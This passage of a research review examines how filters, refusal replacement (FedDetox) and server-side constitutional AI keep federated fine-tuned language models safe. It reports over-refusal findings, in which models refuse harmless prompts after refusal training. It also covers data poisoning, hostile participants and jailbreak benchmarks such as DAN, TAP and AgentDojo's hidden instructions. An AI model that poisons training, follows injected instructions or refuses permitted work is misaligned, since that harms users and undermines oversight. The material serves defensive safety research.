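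The threshold also matters. Across all thresholds, the old detector separated attacks from harmless prompts about as well as the new ones on English text. It failed because it scored some harmless prompts very high, so a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms missed most attacks. Participants comparing filters therefore need to know what share of attacks each one catches at a false-alarm rate they could accept.

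Changing the language may weaken small filters more than large ones. On machine-translated prompts, the larger version of PromptGuard 2 scored 0.995 at separating attacks from harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The smaller version scored 0.942, down from 0.995 in English. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), which describes a compressed filter for small devices, warns that performance varies with model size and language, and recommends the version with 8 billion weights where possible. It adds that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge. For example, a filter cannot tell whether an accusation against a named person is false without information about the case.

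A safety filter's written categories can cause false alarms in specialist fields. Llama Guard 3's definition of specialised advice, for example, covers responses that contain medical, legal or financial advice. If a hospital wanted to train a medical assistant, most of its best examples might count as unsafe.

In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how a change of domain affects safety detection in systems where several agents exchange messages and one compromised agent can mislead the rest. An existing detector, trained on artificial attacks that arrived through the agents' tools, scored 0.999 on more attacks of that kind but only 0.51 on runs from Agent-SafetyBench, which tests agents' behaviour in varied tasks. The score is the probability that the detector ranks an unsafe run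 above a safe one, so 0.51 is barely better than guessing. When Yu and colleagues retrained the same design on data from Agent-SafetyBench, it reached 0.70. Since they changed only the training data, the poor score must have come from the unfamiliar domain.

Qwen3Guard-8B, a general content filter about as large as Llama Guard 3, also performed poorly. It scored 0.57 on Agent-SafetyBench and 0.43 on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in what the agents read. The danger in agent runs often comes from what the agents do together, and each message may look harmless by itself.

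### Filters that read a written policy

Retraining a filter requires labelled examples, often thousands. The alternative is to describe the policy in the filter's input. In Meta's *Llama Guard 3*, the prompt starts with a list of unsafe categories, continues with the conversation and ends with an instruction to assess only the last message. The filter replies "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the message is unsafe, names the categories it violates. Because the list is ordinary text, a developer can edit it. A hospital could delete the specialised advice category, and a group with data like SQuARe's could add a category for responses that predict share prices or other uncertain events.

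This might have let Noh and Baek avoid fine-tuning, but they don't report testing it. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on its own list of categories, so the filter may apply a new category less reliably than a familiar one. Granite Guardian and gpt-oss-safeguard, whose makers expect users to write their own criteria or policies, may suit the task better.

A policy needs to define its categories as well as name them. *Llama Guard* separates the categories of risk from the guidelines that set out what is allowed and forbidden within each. Two banks might both ban "financial advice" while only one of them allows general remarks about diversification. If the guidelines do not cover such remarks, each filter will classify them according to what it learned in training.

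SQuARe shows that it is hard to write guidelines that people apply consistently. The crowd workers agreed moderately well on why a response was unacceptable (an agreement score of 0.53), but poorly on why one was acceptable (0.25). When at least one worker labelled a response as respecting different opinions, all three chose that label in only 11 per cent of cases. A policy that lists specific faults may therefore be easier to apply than one that describes good answers, for people and probably for filters too.

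Yu and colleagues asked general language models to judge the agents' runs from instructions alone, without any training on that domain. On Agent-SafetyBench, the two versions of this method scored 0.53 and 0.54, compared with 0.73 for a detector trained on the domain. They scored higher on R-Judge, where the text of each run makes the danger explicit, at about 0.72, but the trained detector reached 0.90. One of the two versions also blocked between 17 and 54 per cent of harmless runs, depending on the kind of task. A filter built to follow a detailed policy might do better than these general models.

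A written policy has a practical advantage in joint training because the server can send every participant the same few pages of text, and the group can change them without retraining the filter. The participants would still need labelled examples to check that the filter applies the policy as they meant it, but far fewer than they would need to train one.

### Training the filter jointly

Where a written policy is not enough, someone has to train the filter on suitable examples. In Noh and Baek's experiment, the server trained it on 20,000 labelled responses from the same dataset as the participants' private data, but a real server would seldom have such data. The participants could instead train the filter through federated learning, each on its own labelled examples, and then use it to clean their data.

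In *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, Jayathilaka (2025) trained a prompt injection detector in a small experiment with 509 prompts. An existing model turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and three simulated participants each trained a simple classifier on these lists. A server averaged their classifiers over ten rounds. The averaged classifier labelled all 102 test prompts correctly.

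A classifier trained on the pooled data also got all 102 test prompts right, so the test was too easy to show whether federated training reduces accuracy. The test also included only 51 malicious prompts, and a detector that misses 5 per cent of attacks would catch all of them about once in fourteen tries. Jayathilaka acknowledges that the perfect scores reflect a small, controlled dataset. The paper also describes one participant's data as an even mixture in one place and as 90 per cent malicious in another, so it is unclear how much the participants' data differed.

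Yu and colleagues ran a harder test with their own detector, FGLGuard, which has about 500,000 weights and takes about 50 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor. Four simulated participants held separate sets of agent runs. Participants who trained alone averaged 0.67 on Agent-SafetyBench, 0.76 on R-Judge and 0.58 on AgentDojo. With federated training, FGLGuard scored 0.73, 0.90 and 0.68. The older detector, trained on pooled data, scored lower on the first two benchmarks (0.70 and 0.81) and the same on AgentDojo. Pooled training would normally set the upper limit, so some of FGLGuard's lead may come from its different way of representing each agent.

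Joint training does not solve the problem of labelling. For Agent-SafetyBench, a judge model labelled every run as safe or unsafe, so each participant needs such a judge and must trust it. Yu and colleagues compared a sample of the judge's labels with GPT-5's and found only moderate agreement.

They also have a way to choose the threshold without sharing any text. Each participant sends the server the detector's scores on its validation runs and the labels. The server picks the threshold that catches the most unsafe runs while blocking no more than a set share of the safe ones, for example 10 per cent.

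These results came from participants with similar data. In a harder test, Yu and colleagues sorted the runs so that half of the participants had no unsafe examples. With FedAvg, the score on Agent-SafetyBench dropped to 0.52. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the shared weights in each round raised it to 0.58, while the score with pooled training stayed at about 0.70. A hospital with almost no abusive conversations and a public chat service with many could have the same problem if they trained a filter together.

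The server must also decide how much each participant counts. Instead of going by data size alone, as FedAvg does, FGLGuard first gives each domain an equal share and then divides that share by size within the domain:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{D}\cdot\frac{N_k}{\sum_{j \in C(k)} N_j}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of participant $k$, $D$ is the number of domains, $N_k$ is the size of that participant's dataset, and $C(k)$ is the set of participants in the same domain. Suppose a bank holds 900 examples and two hospitals hold 60 and 40. FedAvg gives them weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If banking and medicine are weighted equally as domains, the weights become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

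Yu and colleagues compared the two rules with eight participants from four domains. One domain, the artificial tool attacks, was easy for every trained detector. The scores on the others were:

| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, weighted by size | 0.704 | 0.713 | 0.519 |
| Federated, equal weight per domain | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.589 |
| Pooled data | 0.662 | 0.798 | 0.619 |

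Weighting by size helped Agent-SafetyBench, the largest domain, and hurt the two smaller ones. The cause is less clear. The formula defines size as the number of agents in the training runs, and Yu and colleagues gave every domain 1,000 agents, so both rules should have produced the same weights. If they counted whole runs instead, AgentDojo's share would have fallen from 25 to 12 per cent, which fits its lower score. But R-Judge's share would have risen to 30 per cent, and its score also fell.

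Equal weights help only the domains that take part in training. Detectors trained on a single domain averaged between 0.54 and 0.57 on the other domains, little better than guessing. A hospital that joined a group of banks but contributed no examples could expect little from the banks' filter.

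## Does filtering each participant's data make the shared model safer?

Noh and Baek's fine-tuned filter caught about three quarters of the harmful responses in their data. They simulated federated training with and without the filter to measure how much it protects a shared model. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that already refused nearly all harmful requests. Each of the 20 participants held 1,000 SQuARe responses, about 300 of them harmful. In each of 50 rounds, five participants each trained a LoRA adapter for 25 steps of 16 examples, and the server combined the adapters using FedAvg or SCAFFOLD.

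For the filtered runs, the server sent participants the fine-tuned filter, and they removed whatever it flagged. Each cell below gives the FedAvg result, then the SCAFFOLD result.

| Model | AdvBench safety rate (%) | HHH (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Federated, unfiltered | 72.5 / 72.7 | 49.3 / 49.5 | 2.7 / 2.9 |
| Federated, filtered | 81.2 / 78.8 | 51.8 / 54.6 | 2.4 / 2.7 |

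The original model gave harmful answers to about 2 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. After training with FedAvg, the number rose to 143 without the filter and 98 with it, so the filter prevented about a third of the added harmful answers. With SCAFFOLD, it prevented less than a quarter. The gain on HHH with FedAvg was 11 of 438 questions, which could easily be luck.

The gain may be modest partly because filtering shrinks the dataset without shortening the training. The average participant took part in 12 or 13 rounds and processed about 5,000 examples, which is five passes through its data. If the number of steps stayed the same after filtering, a participant left with 610 examples would go through them about eight times. It would train on harmful responses about 650 times instead of 1,500, a fall of 57 per cent, even though the filter had removed 74 per cent of the harmful responses.

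### How much of the damage came from harmful data

Noh and Baek attribute the loss of safety to the harmful responses, but they did not train a model on the 14,000 acceptable responses alone, so how much damage those would have done is unknown. It could be considerable, because helpfulness scores on MT-Bench collapsed in the unfiltered run and were slightly lower still with the filter, which had removed most of the harmful responses. A likelier cause of the collapse is that the participants trained only on answers to sensitive questions, while MT-Bench also tests skills such as mathematics and coding.

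Safety may have suffered in the same way. *DataShield* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless instructions can still recognise harmful prompts but becomes more compliant in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) links the loss of safety to examples such as failed tool calls and plain coding tasks, which no filter for harmful content would flag.

The scoring may also exaggerate the drop, because Noh and Baek checked answers for set refusal phrases. A model trained on SQuARe's non-evasive responses might object to a request in its own words, and the check could count that as a harmful answer.

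Filtering worked much better in a test where the source of the bad data was known. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7 per cent of unrelated test questions. Rosser and Lee then removed half of the examples, using several methods, and retrained. Random removal reduced the misaligned share to 13.9 per cent. Filtering with a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations reduced it to 2.7 per cent. The classifier caught 76 per cent of the bad examples, about the same share as Noh and Baek's filter.

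This makes it less likely that leftover harmful responses explain all the remaining damage in Noh and Baek's filtered model, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. The share of bad examples caught is also a poor guide to the model's safety by itself. Another of Rosser and Lee's methods caught 71 per cent of them, but 12.2 per cent of the model's answers were still misaligned.

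Training on acceptable responses alone would largely settle whether a better filter could help. If the safety rate stayed near 99.6 per cent, a better filter could recover most of the lost safety. If it fell to about 81 per cent, Noh and Baek's filter had already done nearly all that a filter can do on these data.

### FedDetox: replacing harmful examples on the device

FedDetox, which Zhu and colleagues published in April 2026, is a method for phones and other small devices. It replaces the answers to harmful prompts instead of deleting the examples. Zhu and colleagues assume that participants mean no harm and don't know that their data contain anything unsafe. The method works like this:

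1. On the server, Llama Guard 3 acts as a teacher for MobileBERT, a language model with 25 million weights. The small model learns to label prompts safe or unsafe from more than 14,000 examples, 40 per cent of them malicious.
2. The server sends this small filter to every participant.
3. Before training, the participant runs the filter on each prompt. If the estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe exceeds a threshold, the filter flags it.
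4. For each flagged prompt, the participant builds a DPO pair in which a standard refusal is the preferred answer and the original answer is the rejected one.
5. The participant trains its LoRA adapter by DPO on these pairs together with its unflagged data. The server averages the adapters as usual.

The first step uses knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The small filter minimises

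$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{z_{\text{student}}}{T}\right)\Big\|\,\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{z_{\text{teacher}}}{T}\right)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(y, z_{\text{student}})$$

Here $z$ stands for a model's raw scores, and $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities. The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, the last term penalises wrong labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Dividing the scores by the temperature $T$ makes the probabilities less extreme. If the teacher's score for "unsafe" is 4 higher than its score for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 98 per cent with $T = 1$ and 88 per cent with $T = 2$. The student can then learn more easily which prompts are clear cases and which are borderline. The last term also lets the student improve on the teacher, because Zhu and colleagues applied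 the label "unsafe" to the harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 had missed.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They simulated ten participants and trained for 100 rounds, with two participants in each round. About 40 per cent of the roughly 16,000 prompts were harmful. Many of these came from a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers in which they had swapped the labels. Unfiltered training therefore taught the model to prefer the worse answer, which is a harsher test than adding harmful answers to ordinary training data.

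| Test | Original model | Unfiltered training | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success rate | 10.8% | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| DAN role-play jailbreaks, attack success rate | 83.6% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| TAP adaptive jailbreaks, attack success rate | 67.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts answered in full | 24.0% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 7.2% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
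| TruthfulQA | 46.9% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.6% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.7% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

On plain harmful requests, FedDetox undid most of the damage. Jailbreaks still worked most of the time, as they had on the original model. FedDetox did six points better than the original model on the TAP test, in which an attacking program keeps rewording its request, but the test used only 100 questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

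XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. FedDetox refused 5.6 per cent of the safe prompts, fewer than the original model, so its lower attack success rate did not come from refusing everything.

The results were weaker on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Training on clean data alone gave a score of 45.8 per cent. The harmful data lowered this by 12 points, and FedDetox recovered only 5 of them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the harmful data contained false or deceptive answers. The filter checks only prompts, so it would pass a harmless question with a false answer. On MMLU and GSM8K, FedDetox scored within 1.5 points of training on clean data.

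### Why replacing can beat dropping

Zhu and colleagues also tried deleting the flagged examples instead of replacing them. Deletion reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench from 30.8 to 25.6 per cent, while replacement reduced it to 14.0 per cent. Deletion therefore undid about a quarter of the damage, roughly as much as in Noh and Baek's experiment, and replacement undid 84 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "knowledge void". Deleting a harmful example prevents the model from learning it but does not teach the model to refuse, whereas a replacement pair does.

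This can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect filter that deleted every harmful example would leave only the clean data, and Zhu and colleagues report that training on clean data alone was about as safe as FedDetox. If deletion did much worse, it was probably because the filter missed some harmful examples and replacement made up for them. Suppose 40 of a participant's 100 examples are harmful and the filter catches 30. Deletion leaves the 10 missed examples with no refusals to counteract them, while replacement adds three refusals for each missed example.

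Results from models trained by a single developer provide some independent support. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights from scratch and tested them after further fine-tuning on mathematics. With raw web text, the attack success rate was 38.8 per cent. Keeping only the safest text raised it to 43.8 per cent, perhaps because the model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. Adding unsafe text that a model had rewritten in an educational style lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent, and adding refusals lowered it to 25.1 per cent.

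*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting fine-tuning examples with rewriting the same examples. The researchers estimated which examples most influenced whether a model refused harmful requests, then changed 2.5 per cent of the data. On one set of harmful prompts, the unmodified model scored 0.792 for safety. Deleting the examples that seemed to weaken refusal lowered the score to 0.784, while replacing their answers with refusals raised it to 0.831. Rewriting randomly chosen examples gave only 0.795, so the choice of examples also mattered. Luo and colleagues chose examples for their influence rather than for harmful content, so their result supports FedDetox only indirectly.

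Rosser and Lee's work also suggests that models need examples of refusal. Fine-tuning a model only on coding problems did not make it more likely to refuse harmful requests, but adding the training examples most closely associated with refusal did.

### How refusal training can go wrong

A false alarm does more harm when participants replace examples than when they delete them. If a hospital's filter wrongly flags a question about a drug dose, deletion loses one good example, while replacement trains the model to prefer a refusal to the doctor's correct answer. FedDetox did well on XSTest, but its harmless examples were general instructions, which are fairly easy to tell apart from requests involving hate speech or violence. Harmless examples in a hospital's data would be harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

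Luo and colleagues did see a large increase in over-refusal. Rewriting 2.5 per cent of the examples as refusals cut the model's XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.368 or 0.252, depending on which examples they chose. The drop to 0.252 came with the largest gain in safety.

The wording of the refusals also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the answers in safety training data into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request was harmful. The stock refusals made models more likely to refuse because of superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to take photographs. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. FedDetox uses stock refusals because they need no computation. An explanation has to fit the prompt, so a phone would need to run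 a language model to write it.

FedDetox's filter checks only prompts, so it also misses harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a similar weakness: users can hide their intentions from models that use only the prompt to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to keep its output safe. Noh and Baek's filter checks the prompt and response together, so it can catch some of the examples that FedDetox would miss.

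Reading only the prompt also causes a problem when the stored answer is already a refusal, because FedDetox would then train the model to prefer its standard refusal to a different one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that such pairs can make a model less safe. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct by DPO to refuse harmful prompts, but in over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

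This can happen because DPO rewards a wider gap between the two answers, even if both become less likely. Suppose a model gives the preferred refusal 50 per cent of the time, the rejected refusal 30 per cent and other answers 20 per cent. If training changes these to 25, 3 and 72 per cent, the preferred refusal goes from less than twice as likely as the rejected one to more than eight times as likely. The loss falls, but the model now mostly gives other answers, which may include harmful ones.

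In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the rejected answers complied with harmful requests, so the two answers in each pair were clearly different. Stored conversations with a commercial assistant would probably contain many refusals. A participant could avoid the problem by checking the answer as well as the prompt and leaving existing refusals unchanged. Razin and colleagues reversed the decline by keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs whose answers differed most in the model's internal representation.

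### What the filter costs a device

The compressed filter in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* needs 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 14.9 for the full Llama Guard 3, and began replying within 2.5 seconds on a Motorola phone. The smaller size brings more false alarms. On Meta's internal tests, the compressed filter flagged 8.4 per cent of safe English texts and 13.5 per cent of safe German ones, while the full version flagged 4.0 and 3.2 per cent.

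FedDetox's filter, MobileBERT, is much smaller still and would take up about 0.05 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *MobileBERT*, measured a delay of 62 milliseconds on a Pixel 4 phone. At that speed, a participant could check 1,600 prompts, a tenth of the data in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in less than two minutes. The compressed Llama Guard would need about an hour at 2.5 seconds per prompt. Long prompts would take more time, but the participant has to check its data only once.

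Training would require far more computation on the phone than filtering, because the model it trains has about 60 times as many weights as the filter. Zhu and colleagues ran all their experiments on data-centre chips, so the time on a phone is an estimate. They also don't report how accurate the small filter is, so we can't tell how many more harmful examples a group would miss by choosing it over a larger one.

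### Participants who do not run the filter

A participant could skip the filter without the server detecting it. In both experiments every participant ran the filter, so the effect of a few skipping it is unknown.

Each of Zhu and colleagues' ten participants takes part in about one round in five and supplies half of the average each time. If one of them skipped the filter, roughly a tenth of all updates would come from unfiltered data, and about 4 per cent of the examples behind all the updates would be harmful ones that no filter had checked. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to corrupt DPO training, but an attacker had planted those examples.

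Replacement should limit the effect of such a participant better than deletion, because the other nine would be training the model to refuse, which would counteract that participant's updates to the shared weights. With deletion, the other nine would contribute only ordinary examples.

When training runs across phones, the company that writes the app can make the filter run automatically and exclude devices that are too small to run it. A group of organisations would have to rely on contracts and audits to check that each member filters its data. The server could also look for signs of harmful training in the participants' updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tested this approach with 30 per cent hostile participants, but secure aggregation would hide the individual updates from the server.

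## Can constitutional AI work when the server cannot see the training data?

Constitutional AI needs a model, some harmful prompts and a few written principles, all of which a server can supply without seeing anyone's private data. The server can also merge the participants' updates first and train only the merged model, so secure aggregation is no obstacle. Noh and Baek tested this in the same simulation as their filter. It restored far more of the model's lost safety than filtering did, though it is less clear that the written principles were the reason.

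### From a harmful answer to a training example

Bai and colleagues began with an assistant that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the method proceeds as follows:

1. The model answers the question. It recommends an app for logging in to the neighbour's network.
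2. An instruction asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. A further instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The model now advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. The researchers pair the original question with the rewritten answer and use the pair for supervised training. The pair contains neither the first answer nor the critique.

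A principle here is the pair of instructions in steps 2 and 3. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, some general and some about particular harms. They repeated the two steps four times for each prompt, each time picking a principle at random and revising the latest answer. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. They obtained more than 700,000 revised answers from 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a model on them, adding about 270,000 ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

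In the next stage, preference training, the fine-tuned model writes two new answers to the wifi question. Another model picks the better one using a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested the method on a model with 52 billion weights. Crowd workers found the trained model less harmful than an assistant trained on human ratings of harm. A version trained only on revisions was more harmful than that assistant, so the preference stage contributed a good deal. But too much preference training made the model add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to most harmful prompts.

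Other developers can replace the principles, since they are ordinary text. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its model Apertus to principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

### Fifty training steps after every round

Noh and Baek gave the server 20,000 SQuARe responses that no participant held and that they had also used to fine-tune the filter. They turned these into training examples, each with a harmful response, a critique and a revision. In every round, the server averaged the participants' adapters, then trained the shared adapter on some of these examples before sending it out again. This training included supervised learning on the revisions and DPO, with the revision as the preferred answer and the harmful response as the rejected one. It required no extra work from the participants.

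The procedure departs from the original in several ways:

| | Bai and colleagues | Noh and Baek |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the critiques | Helpful, not trained to avoid harm | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already refuses nearly all harmful requests |
| How the preferred answer is chosen | A model compares two new answers by a principle | The revision always counts as better |
| Ordinary helpful answers in training | About 270,000 | None mentioned |
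| When training happens | Once | 50 steps after every round |

Noh and Baek's way of choosing the preferred answer is a weakness because it treats every revision as certainly better than the first answer. In the original method, the comparing model gives each choice a probability, and Bai and colleagues got much better results from these probabilities than from treating every choice as certain. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the method can only be as good as the gap in quality between the first answer and the revision.

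Part of the server's data may have lacked that gap, because human labellers had already judged half of the 20,000 responses acceptable. If those responses served as rejected answers, DPO trained the model away from acceptable ones. Noh and Baek also describe the model writing its own first answers, which would make the stored responses irrelevant, and the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

The server's total training time depends on how much it trains in each round. A full pass through its examples took 80 minutes on four data-centre graphics processors, so a full pass after each of 50 rounds would have taken about 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days. Noh and Baek instead stopped after 50 steps in each round, which took 3.2 minutes a round and 160 minutes in all, 96 per cent less.

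With 16 examples per step, the server processed 800 examples a round and 40,000 over the run, or two full passes. The saving looks large mainly because the alternative was 50 passes. Bai and colleagues made only one pass over their revised answers. The participants' part of the simulation took 140 minutes with FedAvg, so the server's 160 minutes of training still more than doubled the total time. The 160 minutes also seem to exclude the time the model needed to write 20,000 critiques and revisions, although the server has to produce those only once.

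### What the server's training achieved

Each cell gives the FedAvg result, then the SCAFFOLD result.

| Model | AdvBench safety rate (%) | HHH (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Federated, no protection | 72.5 / 72.7 | 49.3 / 49.5 | 2.7 / 2.9 |
| With server training | 96.2 / 96.5 | 57.3 / 62.6 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
| With server training and filter | 96.3 / 97.1 | 63.7 / 63.9 | 6.1 / 5.8 |

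With FedAvg, the server's training cut the number of AdvBench prompts that got a harmful answer from 143 to 20. This undid 87 per cent of the damage, compared with about a third for the filter alone. The training also restored most of the lost helpfulness, while the filter restored none.

Once the server was training the model, the filter added little on AdvBench, preventing one more harmful answer with FedAvg and three more with SCAFFOLD. On HHH it gained 28 questions out of 438 with FedAvg but only about 6 with SCAFFOLD. Two runs that differ this much are weak evidence for Noh and Baek's claim that the two methods are complementary, though they may be.

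The AdvBench scores may overstate the benefit of the server's training. A model trained on 40,000 examples of revised answers could easily have learned standard wording, which would raise its score on Noh and Baek's check for set phrases. The *Technical Survey* warns of models that learn to repeat safety language without understanding it.

### Did the principles do the work?

The recovery in helpfulness suggests another explanation, that training on the server's examples moved the shared model back towards the way it answered before federated training. The model's MT-Bench score more than doubled, yet the examples all dealt with sensitive questions and cannot have taught it the mathematics and coding in that test. The original Llama model presumably wrote the revisions, so training on them would have restored some of its way of answering. The shared model had moved away from this when it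 was trained on the participants' SQuARe responses, which another language model had written.

If this is right, the server restored behaviour the model had already learned. Training on the model's own answers to harmless questions might then have restored its helpfulness just as well, and perhaps some of its safety. Noh and Baek did not test this. They also did not try replacing the revisions with stock refusals, which would show whether the critique and the principle add anything beyond an example of refusing.

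Zhu and colleagues' FedDetox, which uses stock refusals without principles or critiques, undid 84 per cent of the damage on AdvBench, almost the same share as the server's training. The two experiments used different models, data and scoring, so the similarity may be a coincidence. FedDetox's result still shows that a large recovery is possible without a constitution.

Even in the original work, the details of the constitution had little effect on the amount of harm. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles and saw no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. Asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference for large models, although small ones did better with the critique. The wording of the principles did affect tone, and the model seemed to become less accusatory when Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction.

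A direct test would check whether the trained model follows the particular principles it learned from. *C3AI* (2025) proposes such a test and describes an effective constitution of only 15 principles, chosen from 58 candidates. Noh and Baek instead measured general safety. Suppose a group of hospitals adopted the principle that the model should never name a drug dose without asking the patient's age. A high score on AdvBench would not show whether the model obeyed it.

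As with the filter, the server also had unusually suitable data. Its examples covered the same kinds of question as the participants' harmful responses, and some questions may have been identical. SQuARe contains about 64,000 responses to 37,000 questions, and Noh and Baek describe dividing it by response, so one answer to a question could go to a participant and another to the server. In practice, a server's operator would have to guess which harmful subjects the participants' data contained, or use public collections of harmful prompts.

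The AdvBench results partly address this objection, because the server's training still helped even though AdvBench's direct requests are quite unlike SQuARe's questions. But the original model could already refuse those requests, and restoring refusals the model recently lost is probably easier than teaching it new ones. A harder test would use a kind of harm that the original model had not learned to refuse and the server's examples did not cover.

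The comparison also omits full constitutional AI. Noh and Baek expect that a full pass in every round would work better than 50 steps, but they did not test this, and no run included the stage in which a model compares two new answers. It is therefore unknown how much less effective the shorter version is. They also did not try using the same 160 minutes all at once, after the last round. If that worked equally well, the server would not need to interrupt every round, but participants would receive unsafe copies of the model until then.

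### Can a small model criticise itself?

Bai and colleagues got their main results with a 52-billion-parameter model, while organisations that train together may use one with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated most of the procedure with a version of Llama 3 8B that had no safety training. Zhang first trained it to hold a conversation, then had it criticise and revise its own answers. Zhang trained the model on 10,000 of these revisions and used DPO to train it on 5,000 pairs of answers.

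The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful prompts, fell from 71 to 42 per cent, a useful gain that still left the model complying with about two in five requests. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because of worse answers to follow-up questions. Helpfulness rose in Noh and Baek's experiment only because federated training had already severely reduced it, whereas Zhang started from a working assistant.

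The trained model also began repeating itself, ending an answer with a polite closing line and then writing the same line again and again. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate. The repetition may also account for some of the lost helpfulness.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models. The experiment cannot establish this because it used a single size of model, and a script that deleted repeated emojis might have prevented the most visible failure. The experiment also did not test whether Llama 3 8B could judge which of two answers was safer. Llama 3 8B wrote the critiques and revisions, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose the preferred answer in each pair.

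Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, examined the critiques themselves. They took four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and removed their tendency to refuse, so that the first answers would often be harmful. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them, with no further training.

The two models based on Llama improved most, and the better of the two was trained to reason step by step before answering. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to flag harmful answers. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1, the model Noh and Baek used, often identified the problem but then kept the harmful content and added a warning.

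A revision that keeps the harmful instructions and only adds a warning would be a poor training example, since DPO would train the model to prefer it to the same instructions without the warning. Noh and Baek's procedure has no step that would catch such a revision. The comparison stage in Bai and colleagues' method offers some protection because it evaluates new answers rather than relying on the revision having succeeded.

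Lack of knowledge about harm does not fully explain why the critics were weak. After Chacón Menke and Tan removed its refusals, Qwen 2.5 still scored between 67 and 88 per cent on multiple-choice questions about different kinds of safety. But its score on a separate test of everyday morality fell from 73.7 to 53.7 per cent, close to guessing, because it almost always answered that nothing was wrong. Removing the refusals had evidently damaged Qwen's judgement, so an unmodified Qwen might criticise itself better.

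If the server asked the latest shared model to criticise itself in each round, the critiques might get worse as the participants' harmful data weakened the model. Noh and Baek appear to have prepared the examples once, while the model was still intact. A server operator could do the same and keep the original model to write new examples later.

The server's prompts contain no private data, so the operator could also send them to a stronger model, such as a large commercial one, and use its revisions. Zhang recommends a similar approach, in which a more advanced model checks and cleans the small model's revisions before training. The small model would then learn from a better model instead of from itself, but this hardly matters to a group that only wants a safe assistant.

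Flawed critiques can still be useful. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its first answers. The small models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones of the same size may well be better critics. On this evidence, a small model can criticise itself usefully if it already has sound safety training, but someone should read a sample of the revisions before the server trains on them.

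### What the server's training may undo

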